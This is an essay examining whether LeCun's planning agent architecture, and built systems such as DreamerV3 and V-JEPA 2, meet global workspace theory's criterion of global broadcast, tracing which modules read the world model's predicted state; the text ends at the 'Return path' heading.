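# Does a world model read by cost, actor and memory modules perform global broadcast?

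## Global workspace theory and the objective-driven agent

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988 to explain what separates conscious from unconscious processing. On his account, information becomes conscious when it gains a place in a shared channel of small capacity and the channel makes it available to many specialised systems at once. Followers of the theory call this sharing global broadcast.

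The computer scientist Yann LeCun has proposed a design for artificial systems called the objective-driven agent. A learned world model predicts the results of possible actions, and the agent takes the action whose predicted results have the lowest cost. Several parts of the agent use the same prediction, which looks something like a broadcast. Whether it is one matters for deciding whether global workspace theory would count such an agent as conscious.

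### Baars's theory and its neuronal version

Baars started from the modularity of the mind. Vision, language and the control of movement each depend on specialised processors, which run fast and in parallel with little exchange between them. This works well for routine tasks, such as recognising a face or keeping one's balance, which people can do without any awareness of how, but badly for new tasks that require combining what one sees with what one remembers and wants. Baars proposed the workspace to solve this problem. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that in conscious processing, one piece of information wins out over the others for a moment, and every processor able to receive it can then use it.

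Baars's best-known comparison is with a theatre, where a spotlight picks out a small part of the stage and a large audience watches from the dark. What is in the spotlight corresponds to the conscious content, and the audience members correspond to specialised processes, none of them conscious on its own. Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013), in *Global Workspace Dynamics*, keep the word "audience" and add that each member interprets the common signal using its own local knowledge. They also compare the broadcast to a fire alarm, which goes out to everybody because nobody can know beforehand exactly which responders will be needed.

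Baars and colleagues put the capacity of the global workspace at one to four unrelated items, and they think a single broadcast lasts about 100 to 200 milliseconds. They write that the theory is driven in part by the question of how such a small capacity can go together with such wide access. They tentatively answer that wide access may require a small capacity.

*Qu'est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, Dehaene's lecture course at the Collège de France, gives a more everyday example. When a car's low-fuel light comes on, the driver becomes aware of it and can then mention it to a passenger, look for a petrol station or give up on arriving early. The car's electronics contain the same information, but nothing comparable happens in them. Dehaene attributes this to present machines being made up of special-purpose programs, so one program can hold a piece of information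 while the others run without it. He argues that unconscious processing in the human brain works the same way.

*Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020) sorts the processors that receive the broadcast in Baars's theory by their relation to time. Memory deals with the past, sensory input and attention with the present, and value systems, motor plans and verbal report with the future. LeCun's agent also has a memory, a measure of value and a planner of actions, which is a good part of the reason to compare it with a global workspace.

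Baars had looked for the workspace in the brain's diffuse activating system, which runs from the brainstem through the thalamus. Mashour and colleagues object that this confuses how awake a person is with what the person is aware of. In 1998, Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux proposed a different candidate, the global neuronal workspace. In their version, the brain has a second computational space besides its local processors, made up of neurons with long axons. These neurons are spread widely over the cortex but are densest in the prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal regions. They exchange signals with the local processors, and in doing so can strengthen one processor's contribution and suppress another's.

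Content enters this network through ignition, a sudden and self-sustaining spread of activity. Mashour and colleagues describe simulations in which ignition happens in two stages. First, a brief wave of activity travels from sensory areas to higher ones, and its size depends directly on the strength of the stimulus. Slower feedback connections then amplify the activity that triggered them. If the wave was strong enough, this amplification sustains itself and the whole network enters a stable active state, in which one subset of workspace neurons codes for the current content and inhibition silences the rest. A weaker stimulus produces a similar wave, but it dies away. A stimulus that arrives while an earlier one is still igniting the network may go unseen, an effect called the attentional blink.

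Ignition is thought to be how content enters the workspace in brains, and broadcast follows. A machine could perhaps broadcast content without ignition. Dehaene and Naccache regard special neurons with long axons as largely irrelevant to whether machines can process information consciously. But when they examine a language model for signs of a workspace, they look for all-or-none entry into it, and they list the fact that this has not been fully demonstrated among the differences from the human case.

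The evidence for the neuronal theory is extensive, but one large experiment has gone partly against it. In many studies, brain activity on trials where people see or hear a stimulus diverges sharply from activity on trials where they miss it, some 200 to 300 milliseconds after onset. Mashour and colleagues cite a study of vision, hearing and touch in which activity in visual areas revealed whether a person had detected a sound, as one would expect if content is broadcast throughout the brain. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium tested the theory against integrated information theory, a rival that ties consciousness to the integrated causal structure of a system and locates it towards the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories helped to fix the predictions in advance. According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Rethinking Consciousness* (2025), seven laboratories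 tested 256 participants with three methods of recording brain activity. They did not find the sustained synchronisation in posterior regions that the rival theory needed. Nor did they find the second ignition that the workspace theory predicted when a stimulus disappears, although some conscious content did show up in prefrontal cortex. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, argue that weak instruments cannot explain this failure, since the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the stimulus appeared. A reply in the theory's defence, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace…’*, stresses that onset ignition did occur in the predicted window and that the experiment used only clearly visible stimuli, so it could not compare conscious with unconscious processing. The second point is fair, but it does not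 account for the missing offset response. A later plan for tests in monkeys and mice, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, makes no strong prediction about offset for the theory, on the ground that a subject may not notice an offset that has no bearing on its task. This is reasonable, but it means that a missing offset response in those tests would not count strongly against the theory.

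### Access and experience

"Conscious" has at least two senses in this literature, which are usually distinguished following the philosopher Ned Block. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience, such as the taste of coffee as opposed to the ability to say that one is drinking it. Global workspace theory is primarily a theory of access. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige argue that a theory specifying when a content becomes globally available answers a question about access, and that its success in doing so is not direct evidence about feeling.

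Dehaene and Naccache, two of the theory's leading defenders, hold that to be conscious of something is simply for it to enter the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less". They expect that once the processing is understood in detail, no raw feeling will seem left over to explain. Block and the neuroscientist Victor Lamme disagree. When a stimulus strongly activates the visual system but the person cannot report it because they are attending to something else, Dehaene classes it as preconscious, whereas Block and Lamme think the person may already feel it without having access to it. It is hard to see what measurement would settle this, and Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige take that as a reason to distrust the strong version of Block's distinction.

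Whether a given agent meets the theory's condition doesn't depend on how these disputes are settled. Someone who thinks the theory is false, or true only of access, can still work out what it implies about a particular design. The 2025 results also have little bearing on that question, because they concern the timing of activity in human prefrontal cortex rather than what broadcast is.

For machines, Dehaene and Naccache divide the condition into two parts. The first, C1, is global availability, meaning that the system can select a piece of information and make it available for flexible use. Broadcast belongs to this part. The second, C2, is self-monitoring, in which the system gathers information about itself, such as how likely it is to be wrong, and reasons with it.

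### LeCun's agent

LeCun set out his design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. He calls the document a position paper and claims little originality for the parts of the design, only for how he combined them. The name objective-driven AI came later.

The design centres on a world model, which *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) defines as a model that predicts the state of the world at time *t* + 1 from its state at time *t* and an imagined action. An agent with such a model can predict the results of actions without performing them. LeCun's example is a driver going too fast into a bend. A system that learns by trial and error might need thousands of attempts to learn that the car will skid, whereas a person who understands everyday physics can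 foresee it.

The world model predicts an abstract representation that leaves out detail the agent does not need. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver, who has to anticipate the other cars but not the position of each leaf on the trees by the road. The predicted state is therefore a vector, or a set of vectors, rather than a picture of the road.

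The full agent has six modules.

- The configurator takes input from all the other modules and sets them up for the task at hand, by adjusting their parameters and where their attention goes.
- The perception module turns signals from the sensors into an estimate of the current state of the world.
- The world model fills in what perception has missed and predicts future states, including those that would follow from a proposed sequence of actions.
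- The cost module reduces a state to a single number that stands for the agent's "discomfort", adding a built-in cost that training cannot change to a trained critic's forecast of future cost.
- The actor computes candidate sequences of actions, looks for the one with the lowest predicted cost and sends its first action to the effectors.
- The short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states, along with the costs that go with them.

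Much of the agent's design is still a sketch. Meta AI's list of open problems includes how to train the critic, how to build the configurator and exactly how the agent should use its short-term memory. LeCun also leaves open how the configurator might learn to break a complex task into subgoals. Any verdict about broadcast in the agent therefore applies to a design on paper. Where that design doesn't specify how the modules connect, two builders could follow it faithfully and produce agents that differ in whether they perform global broadcast.

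The resemblance to a global workspace goes slightly beyond the list of modules. LeCun hypothesizes that humans and other animals have a single world-model engine, somewhere in the prefrontal cortex, which they reconfigure for each task. Sharing one engine lets the agent use knowledge from one task in another, but it also limits the agent to one task at a time. Workspace theorists describe conscious thought in fairly similar terms and also give the prefrontal cortex a leading role.

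LeCun declines to speculate about whether some version of the architecture could have something like consciousness, and only mentions the work of Dehaene and his collaborators. He describes C1 as largely to do with the modulation of attention, and C2 as to do with a self-monitoring ability that the configurator might need. His description of C1 emphasizes selecting information over sharing it. Treating the predicted state as broadcast content is an interpretation of the design that has to be argued for.

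### One state, several readers

The interpretation rests on how the agent uses the state its world model predicts. The cost module evaluates this state, the short-term memory stores it, and the actor uses it to choose actions. Whether the actor receives the state itself or only a signal computed from it depends on details of the data flow. A reader of a representation is any module that takes it as input. The predicted state has few readers, and the designer chose them. Each connection runs from one module to another and carries the same kind of content at every step, which can be called fixed point-to-point wiring.

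The slogans of global workspace theory do not settle whether a state is globally broadcast if several modules read it by design. "Available to many specialised systems" seems to fit, if the three modules here (cost, actor and memory) count as many. The comparison to a fire alarm fits less well, because an alarm goes out to everyone when nobody knows who will need it, whereas the designer of LeCun's agent knew from the start which modules would need the prediction.

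If fixed wiring is enough for global broadcast, the agent satisfies the broadcast part of C1 just by being built to plan, and the remaining questions under the theory are whether it selects what it shares and whether it monitors itself. Otherwise, however well the agent planned, its predictions would count under the theory as unconscious, like the processes that keep a person upright.

If the wiring of LeCun's agent is enough to count as global broadcast, then so is the wiring of some industrial controllers. LeCun compares the agent's planning to model-predictive control, an engineering method that chooses actions by predicting their results. A chemical plant controller that uses this method passes a predicted state to a cost function and an optimiser, and it may well log its predictions too. Anyone who counts the agent as broadcasting but not the controller has to identify a difference between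 them that matters in global workspace theory.

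## How the predicted state reaches each module

Whether LeCun's agent broadcasts its predicted state depends partly on where that state goes. For example, suppose a kitchen robot built to his design has to push a tray holding a full cup along a counter to the sink. Its world model predicts that the cup will tip at the planned speed. Some modules may then receive this prediction, while others receive only a number computed from it, which can't be used to recover any information about the cup.

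LeCun describes two ways for the agent to get from perception to action, which he calls Mode-1 and Mode-2 by analogy with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast, automatic System 1 and slow, deliberate System 2. Only Mode-2 uses the predicted state to choose an action.

### Acting without a prediction

In Mode-1, the reactive mode, an encoder in the perception module turns the sensory input x into a representation of the current state, s₀ = Enc(x). A policy module in the actor maps that state directly to an action, a₀ = A(s₀). The policy module may also read the short-term memory to retrieve earlier states or an action that suits the current state. The cost module computes the cost of the current state and stores the state and its cost together.

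In reactive mode, the actor reads the perceived state rather than a predicted one. The world model need not run, though LeCun allows it to run for one step so that the agent can compare its prediction with what the sensors register next and correct the model. The agent uses that prediction only for learning. A robot in this mode might slow down near full cups out of a habit learned in training, without representing at that moment that a cup will tip.

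More modules may read the perceived state than the predicted one. LeCun suggests that an agent could have several policy modules working at the same time, each specialised for a set of tasks, whereas the single world model serves one task at a time.

### The planning loop

Mode-2 is the planning mode, and a single episode goes as follows.

1. The perception module encodes the current state s₀, and the cost module computes its cost.
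2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, a₀ to aₙ₋₁.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow, one after another, with sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ).
4. The cost module computes a cost for each predicted state and adds them up: F = C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(sₙ).
5. The actor changes the actions so as to lower F. Steps 2 to 5 may repeat many times.
6. The actor sends the first action, or the first few, to the effectors.
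7. The short-term memory stores the states and their costs, and the next episode begins.

In the equation in step 3, the world model itself reads the predicted state, because it needs each prediction to make the next one. The other reader inside the loop is the cost module. LeCun builds both of its parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic, from smaller submodules. The intrinsic cost is a weighted sum, u₁·IC₁(s) + u₂·IC₂(s) + …, in which each term comes from a separate submodule and all the submodules take the same state s. For a robot, he suggests terms for things like excessive force, dangerous heat and wasted power. The kitchen robot might have another for spilled liquid.

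This makes it hard to say how many readers the predicted state has. LeCun's diagram shows one cost module, but that module may contain a dozen specialised evaluators, all reading the same vector. If global broadcast required a minimum number of readers, whether the architecture qualified could depend on how finely the designer had divided the diagram.

The world model also usually predicts more than one state. Because the world is not fully predictable, LeCun gives the model extra inputs, called latent variables, that represent what the agent does not know. With one setting of these variables, the model might predict that the cup tips, and with another, that it only wobbles. Two settings at each step yield 1,024 possible futures after ten steps, so he expects the agent to search only some of them. The cost module evaluates each future that the search reaches, and most of these futures will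 never happen.

LeCun extends the loop to planning at several levels. A second encoder turns the state into a more abstract one, suited to longer forecasts, and an upper-level actor looks for abstract actions that lower the cost of the abstract predictions. These actions are conditions for the lower level to satisfy. For the kitchen robot, one might be that after two seconds the tray is halfway to the sink and the cup is still full. A lower-level cost module measures how closely the detailed predictions meet that condition. The upper level passes down the condition but not the abstract prediction behind it. Recent work on this part of the design includes *H-JEPA* (2026), on hierarchical world models for visual planning.

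These are the main connections in LeCun's design, with what each one carries:

| From | To | What it carries | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Actor's policy | Current state | Reactive mode |
| Perception | Cost module | Current state | Both modes |
| Perception | World model | Current state | Planning; optional in reactive mode |
| Actor | World model | Proposed actions | Planning |
| World model | Cost module | Predicted states | Planning |
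| Cost module | Actor | A gradient, or a scalar if the search does without gradients | Planning |
| World model | Actor's policy | Predicted state | Only if a trained policy drafts the plan, or while it learns from one |
| World model | Memory | A query, or a new value to store | While predicting or filling gaps |
| Memory | World model | The reply to a query | While predicting or filling gaps |
| Cost module | Memory | A time, a state and a scalar cost | Planning |
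| Memory | Critic | An earlier state and a later scalar cost | Training the critic |
| Memory | Actor's policy | The reply to a query: earlier states or a stored action | Optional in reactive mode |
| All other modules | Configurator | Not specified | Not specified |
| Configurator | Perception, world model, cost module, actor | Settings | When preparing for a task |

### What the actor receives

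In the ordinary planning loop, the actor may not receive the predicted state at all, so it is only partly right to say that the cost module, the actor and the memory all read it.

In LeCun's design, when the world model and the cost are smooth enough, the actor receives an estimate of the gradient, which is how fast the total cost would change with a small change in each action. The agent computes this estimate by backpropagation, applying the chain rule backwards from the cost, through the world model's predictions, to the actions. The actor then shifts each action in the direction that lowers the cost.

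An invented example shows how much of the predicted state a gradient leaves out. The cup leans by two degrees for every centimetre per second of arm speed, and the cost is the square of the lean divided by 100. At 10 centimetres per second, the predicted lean is 20 degrees, the cost is 4 and the gradient with respect to speed is 0.8. If the tray holds a pan of soup instead, the soup climbs the side of the pan by one millimetre for every centimetre per second, and the cost is 0.04 times the square of the climb. At the same speed, the cost is again 4 and the gradient again 0.8, so the actor receives the same numbers even though the cost module received a different state.

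The predicted lean went into computing the gradient, so the prediction did control the action. On a loose reading of "available for the control of action", that could be enough. But the actor could use what it received only to lower this one cost, and could not treat a tipping cup differently from a slopping pan.

A second objection is that the division between actor and world model is only a choice about how to describe the system. Backpropagation runs through both, and a programmer could put the optimiser and the world model in a single block, which would then contain the predicted state. That is fair, but merging them doesn't help the case for broadcast, because the actor would no longer be a separate system to which the world model makes its content available.

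Whether the actor handles predicted states also depends on the search method. LeCun doesn't prescribe one, and he expects gradient-based methods to fail where a small change in action changes the cost abruptly, as when a cup tips over. A method that compares the total costs of whole action sequences needs only one number per sequence. Dynamic programming, which he also lists, finds the lowest-cost way to continue from each state, so it has to distinguish between states. Tree search usually keeps the predicted states as nodes in its tree. An actor that uses either of the last two methods does handle predicted states, although it may do little with them except track which state each plan has reached.

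In one clear exception, the actor reads the content of the prediction. After planning, the agent can train its policy A to imitate the result, adjusting it until A(sₜ) is close to the action that planning chose for that state. The trained policy can then draft the next plan. The world model predicts sₜ₊₁, the policy reads it and proposes aₜ₊₁ = A(sₜ₊₁), and this repeats to the end of the sequence. The usual optimisation then improves the draft. In the kitchen, the policy could read a predicted state in which the cup has begun to lean and propose drawing the arm back. LeCun offers this as a way to speed up planning, so two robots could both follow his design even if only one has an actor that reads predicted states.

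### Memory, critic and configurator

The short-term memory receives predicted states, though LeCun describes this in more than one way. Where he explains how the critic learns, the intrinsic cost module stores a time, a state and the cost of that state in the memory. Elsewhere, the world model itself stores new values in the memory and queries it. The memory compares each query with its stored keys and returns an average of the corresponding values, weighted toward the closest matches.

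In a third passage, the memory holds the state of the world as separate entries for separate things. In LeCun's example, someone moves a bottle from the kitchen to the dining room, and only the entries for the bottle and the two rooms need to change. The world model outputs a list of changes, each with an indication of where to write it. A prediction that the cup will tip would change the entries for the cup and the tray, but not the fridge. In this version, the memory receives only the changes and has to combine them with its old entries to form a complete predicted state.

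A stored prediction is of little use until something retrieves it. The clearest example LeCun gives is training the critic. The critic retrieves an earlier state sₜ and the intrinsic cost k steps later, then adjusts itself to reduce the squared error ‖IC(sₜ₊ₖ) − TC(sₜ)‖², where IC is the intrinsic cost and TC is the critic's forecast. The stored states may come from perception or from planning, so the critic can learn from a spill that the robot only predicted. The critic thus uses predicted states when it helps to evaluate a plan and again, perhaps much later, when it learns from the record.

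It is harder to tell what reaches the configurator, because LeCun leaves its input connections out of his diagram for clarity and doesn't specify what they carry. The world model might send it the full predicted state, a summary or only a measure of uncertainty. VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines* describes the actor, rather than the configurator, as receiving input from all the other modules. LeCun's text doesn't support this description, which overstates how many modules the actor reads from.

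The wiring also isn't completely fixed, because the configurator can change the weights on the terms of the cost, route signals and switch on parts of a network. For example, before the robot picks up a tray of full cups, the configurator might raise the weight on spills. The same predicted state can therefore have different effects from one task to the next, although the cost module receives it every time. Whether this counts as selection in the workspace theorists' sense is a separate question.

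### One state, five networks: DreamerV3

LeCun's design leaves so much open that it helps to look at systems people have built, such as DreamerV3. Its developers tested this learning agent on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It was the first to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. DreamerV3 maximises reward instead of minimising cost, but the two are equivalent here because reward can be treated as negative cost.

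*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) defines the model state as the pair of hₜ and zₜ. A recurrent network computes hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), a running summary of the past. An encoder combines hₜ with the new sensory input to produce zₜ, a representation of the present moment. When the agent is imagining and has no sensory input, another network predicts zₜ from hₜ alone.

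Five networks take this state as input. One predicts the reward, another predicts whether the episode will continue, and a decoder reconstructs the sensory input. The actor chooses an action, and the critic estimates the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones weighted less. In this design, several fixed modules, including the actor, do read one shared representation.

DreamerV3's actor reads predicted futures only during training. The world model and the actor together generate imagined sequences from recorded starting points, with a prediction horizon of 16 steps. The actor learns from the states in these sequences and from a scalar that measures how far the return exceeded the critic's estimate. When the trained agent acts, it samples an action from the actor without planning ahead, and the actor reads an estimate of the present state. For example, a kitchen robot running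 DreamerV3 could have trained on thousands of imagined sequences with leaning cups. At the counter, its actor would read a state with an upright cup and a moving arm, and would slow the arm down without any prediction of a spill.

DreamerV3's equations connect the state to five networks, but only the connection to the actor affects what the trained agent does. An engineer could delete the reward predictor, the continuation predictor, the decoder and the critic after training, and the agent would go on choosing the same actions.

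Dreamer 4, the successor to DreamerV3, uses a transformer, a network that divides its input into units called tokens and passes information between them through a mechanism called attention. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) add agent tokens, from which small networks predict actions and rewards. Agent tokens can draw on all the other tokens, but no other token can draw on them. This is meant to ensure that the agent's current task influences the world model's predictions only through the agent's actions. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026), which reproduces the system, describes the same one-way arrangement. The actor can therefore affect the world model's predictions only through the actions it chooses. Attention also makes access to the predicted state more flexible than in DreamerV3, because the weight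 an agent token gives to each part of the scene can change from moment to moment over the same connection.

### Search in place of an actor: V-JEPA 2

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-authored, comes closer to the planning mode in LeCun's paper. The team first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The encoder turns a camera frame into a 16 by 16 grid with 1,408 numbers at each point, or about 360,000 numbers. The predictor takes this grid, the gripper's position and a proposed action, and predicts the next grid.

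A goal image replaces the intrinsic cost and the critic. The encoder turns a picture of the finished task into a map g, and the cost of a plan is ‖ẑ − g‖₁, the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted map ẑ and g. For the kitchen robot, the picture would show the tray beside the sink and the cup upright. A predicted spill would raise a plan's cost only because it makes the predicted scene differ from the picture.

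A search procedure called the cross-entropy method chooses the actions, in place of a learned actor. It draws random action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, and the predictor predicts the state each would lead to. The search keeps the sequences with the lowest costs, shifts the distribution towards them and draws again. After several rounds it returns the average sequence, and the robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture and plans again. In one test by Assran and colleagues, planning one step ahead with 800 samples in each of 10 rounds took 16 seconds per action.

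*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) sets out the search algorithm line by line for a planner of the same type. The search selects action sequences by their costs and computes the new distribution from those sequences alone, without using the predicted states. So in the V-JEPA 2 test, only a distance calculation read each of the roughly 8,000 maps predicted per action, reducing its 360,000 numbers to one. In longer plans, the predictor also reads its own output. The planner has no separate memory module and no configurator, which sets subgoals in LeCun's design. In pick-and-place tasks, a timetable switched the robot from one goal image to the next, after 4 steps and then after another 10.

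This narrow wiring was enough for handling real cups. Over ten trials in each of two laboratories, a robot using V-JEPA 2 grasped a cup 65% of the time and moved one to its target 80% of the time. Octo, which imitates demonstrations instead of planning, succeeded 15% of the time on each task. V-JEPA 2 grasped boxes only 25% of the time. Success at such tasks is evidence that the predictions are good, but it doesn't show much about how many modules receive them.

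Assran and colleagues suggest that training a policy in the model's imagination could shorten the search by giving it a better starting point. This would add the connection from predicted state to actor that LeCun describes as optional. A larger successor, *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), increases the predictor from 300 million parameters to as many as 8 billion, but the cost is still the distance to a single goal image, and no learned policy proposes actions. On a real arm, the largest model grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50% and completed the pick-and-place task in 27%, without intermediate goals. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object. Larger models did better because they predicted better; no new modules were added to read the predictions. *LeWorldModel* (2026) also uses the cross-entropy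 method, with 300 candidate plans in each of 30 rounds.

Zholus and colleagues also trained a decoder that turns predicted maps back into video, so that people can see what the model predicts. The decoder is another reader of the predicted state, but it has no effect on the robot's actions. Counting readers is therefore not enough to judge how close the robot is to global broadcast, since attaching a display would raise the count.

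Other recent work moves away from search. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) jointly trains one network to produce actions and another to predict future states, both on top of a frozen encoder. It also discusses Yuan and colleagues' FastWAM, in which learning to predict the future improved the policy even though the deployed agent no longer makes the predictions. A kitchen robot of that type might be careful with cups because it learned to predict spills in training, but it would have no predicted state for any module to read when it acts.

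## What published accounts require of broadcast

Most definitions of global broadcast require more than having several modules read the same state, so several modules in LeCun's agent can read the predicted state without the agent broadcasting it. The definitions differ in what else they require, and some are vague.

Descriptions of broadcast have been vague from the start. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2001), in *Are we explaining consciousness yet?*, quotes Baars's 1988 description of a society of specialists with a working memory "whose contents can be broadcast to the system as a whole". The words "can be" leave open whether the contents must reach any specialist, and "the system as a whole" may or may not mean every specialist. Baars and Franklin (2003) write instead that the contents go to "many" specialised networks, and add that the workspace can also integrate the networks that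 supply its input. Ten years later, Baars and colleagues defined the workspace as a hub of "binding and propagation", which suggests combining signals and then passing on the result. Anyone checking a robot's wiring diagram against these phrases would first have to make them more exact.

### Two checklists

Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, turned several theories of consciousness into lists of indicators, properties that make an AI system a better candidate for consciousness if the theory is right. They give four for global workspace theory, in order of increasing strength:

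- GWT-1: the system has several specialised parts that can operate in parallel, which they call modules.
- GWT-2: a workspace of limited capacity creates a bottleneck, and a selective attention mechanism controls what enters it.
- GWT-3, in their exact words: "Global broadcast: availability of information in the workspace to all modules".
- GWT-4: attention depends on the system's current state, so that the system can use the workspace to query one module after another during a complex task.

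The bottleneck in GWT-2 means that the workspace has less capacity than the combined capacity of the modules feeding it. The modules can be fairly ordinary parts of a neural network. They need not be isolated from one another or have their functions assigned before training.

*Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* (Tait, Rode and Bensemann, 2026) gives a longer checklist for language models and for systems built from them. In the checklist, W stands for the candidate workspace state, C for the process that selects what enters that state, and G for the system's goal.

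- M1, global availability: several processes can write to W, several can read it, and W supports at least two distinct functions, such as planning and reporting.
- M2, concurrency: several parts both read W and supply candidate contents for it, and none of them has to wait for the others to finish.
- M3, selection: in each cycle, C picks one content or a limited set from several candidates, and the rejected ones do not gain comparable influence.
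- M4, limited capacity: only *k* items get in at a time, and an overloaded system sets priorities instead of failing arbitrarily.
- M5, persistence: W keeps its content over several steps, despite distractions, until the system has reason to revise it.
- M6, goals: a change in G, with the inputs held fixed, changes what enters W and which action the system takes.

Tait and colleagues consider the six markers jointly necessary, and plausibly sufficient, for a workspace-like architecture, but leave open whether such an architecture would be conscious. They do not count a state that resembles W if it feeds only one function, serves only to generate explanations, or has no effect because behaviour is hard-coded. The decoder that turned a robot's predictions into video for people to watch would presumably not count as evidence of a workspace-like architecture.

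GWT-3 requires availability to all modules, while M1 requires causal influence on two functions. Most of the disagreement, here and in the older literature, is about five things: how many modules can read the shared state (breadth), whether they all receive the same content (common content), whether contents must compete to enter it (selection), whether the modules that read it can also write to it (a return path), and whether they use what they receive (use).

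### Breadth

Breadth is how many of a system's specialised modules can read the shared state. Mashour and colleagues are inconsistent about how much breadth they require. They write in the text that broadcast information becomes available to "many local processors", but in a caption that it goes "to all other processors". In his 2026 lectures, Dehaene also describes broadcast to all modules.

Dehaene and Naccache (2001) think at least five kinds of system must take part in the human workspace: perception, movement, long-term memory, evaluation and the control of attention. These match LeCun's modules surprisingly well, with the actor corresponding to movement, the cost module to evaluation and the configurator to the control of attention. But the predicted state is only certain to reach the cost module and the memory, which is short-term rather than long-term, and LeCun describes no connection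 that carries the predicted state to perception.

A machine may not need the same five. Dehaene and Naccache inferred them from the great variety of things that people can consciously process, and Butlin and colleagues count the choice of modules among the unsolved problems in applying the theory. Tait and colleagues give the lowest figure, two, but they mean two functions that differ in a non-trivial way. LeCun's cost module might contain a dozen evaluators, but counted this way they would probably amount to one function, because they all score states.

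An experiment on reaching helps explain why breadth matters. Some visual illusions make one of two equal objects look shorter, but when people reach for it quickly, their fingers open to fit its true size. The motor system has accurate information that the person cannot report. If the person has to wait before reaching, the illusion begins to affect the grip. Dehaene and Naccache conclude that the accurate information was unconscious and could not survive the delay. So information can guide an action well without being broadcast, and the same might be true of a prediction that only a cost function reads.

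Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, uses the same illusions to illustrate the possibility that consciousness comes in degrees. In Dehaene's theory, a content either enters the workspace completely or stays out. Dennett allows that a content might influence some processes but not others and be partly conscious. If Dennett is right, there may be no exact number of readers at which broadcast begins.

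### Common content

Common content means that all the readers receive the same content from the shared state at any one time, though its form may differ between readers. *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory* (VanRullen and Kanai, 2020) defines broadcast as translation into "a format suitable for the latent space of all other modules".

A latent space is the space of vectors in which a neural network represents things such as shapes, word meanings or movements. In VanRullen and Kanai's design, each module has its own latent space, and the workspace is another one that translates between them. The workspace may be as large as any single module's space, or larger, but it must be much smaller than all of them together. When attention selects a module, the system copies that module's vector into the workspace and immediately translates it for every other module. If the vision module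 recognises a tiger, a vector for the word "tiger" and a plan for running away appear in the workspace, in the formats that the language and motor modules would need.

The translator can learn this with few or no matched examples through an objective called cycle consistency. If T_AB translates from module A to module B and T_BA translates back, training makes T_BA(T_AB(x)) as close as possible to x.

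VanRullen and Kanai use cycle consistency only for training, but it suggests a rough test for common content, which is whether the original prediction can be recovered from a module's version of it. If the kitchen robot's speech module turns a predicted spill into a sentence, one could recover the prediction of a tipping cup from that sentence, but not from the gradient that the actor receives in LeCun's ordinary planning loop, because a slopping pan of soup can produce the same gradient. This test is too strict, because a motor module may have no way to represent the cup's colour, which would then be lost in the round trip. A fairer version would require only that contents calling for different responses from a reader reach it as different signals. The gradient fails this version too if cups and pans need different handling.

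Dehaene and Naccache took almost the opposite view of format in 2001. On their account, the workspace makes information available to other processes "in its original format", with no second copy for a "conscious audience". Dennett likewise thinks that contents can become conscious while "staying right where they are". This disagreement matters less for a machine than it seems to, because some translation has to happen either in the workspace or in the reader, and a network trained on the world model's output can learn to read it as it is. On this view, LeCun's diagram would not need a box labelled "workspace", which it lacks.

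Mashour and colleagues suggest combining the neuronal theory with Bayesian inference. Workspace neurons would hold a compressed model of some aspect of the world and broadcast its predictions to lower areas, which would send back signals that confirm or correct the model. This would make the workspace itself close to a world model. But each area would presumably receive a different part of the model's predictions, such as predictions about sights for a visual area and about sounds for an auditory area, so the areas would receive common content only in a loose sense.

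### Selection

Selection occurs when several contents are candidates for the shared state at once, only a limited number enter, and the rest do not gain comparable influence by another route in the meantime. Every account considered here requires some form of selection. Dehaene holds that people consciously process only one mental object at a time, while Tait and colleagues leave the number that can enter, *k*, open.

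Only some kinds of attention select content for broadcast. Dehaene describes a pyramid of attentional processes, many of which work on unconscious material, and only the last controls entry to the workspace. So a network may give more weight to one part of a scene than another without selecting anything for broadcast. Tait and colleagues also exclude rules that always favour the latest input or follow a fixed order of priority regardless of the evidence. A channel that always carries the output of one particular module therefore does not select, however small its capacity.

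In VanRullen and Kanai's design, by contrast, a world model would have to compete for entry to the workspace. They list it as one of the modules that could surround the workspace, along with vision, language and memory. The workspace sends out a query vector that reflects the current task, each module sends out a key, and a module enters if its key matches the query. A very salient or surprising input has what they call a "master key", which works whatever the task. A prediction that the cup will tip might enter this way while the robot was working on another task.

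Writers also differ about whether selection is part of broadcast or comes before it. Dehaene's C1 combines the two, while Butlin and colleagues separate them into GWT-2 (selection) and GWT-3 (broadcast). The difference is one of wording, because GWT-3 concerns information "in the workspace", which information can enter only through GWT-2's bottleneck.

### Return path

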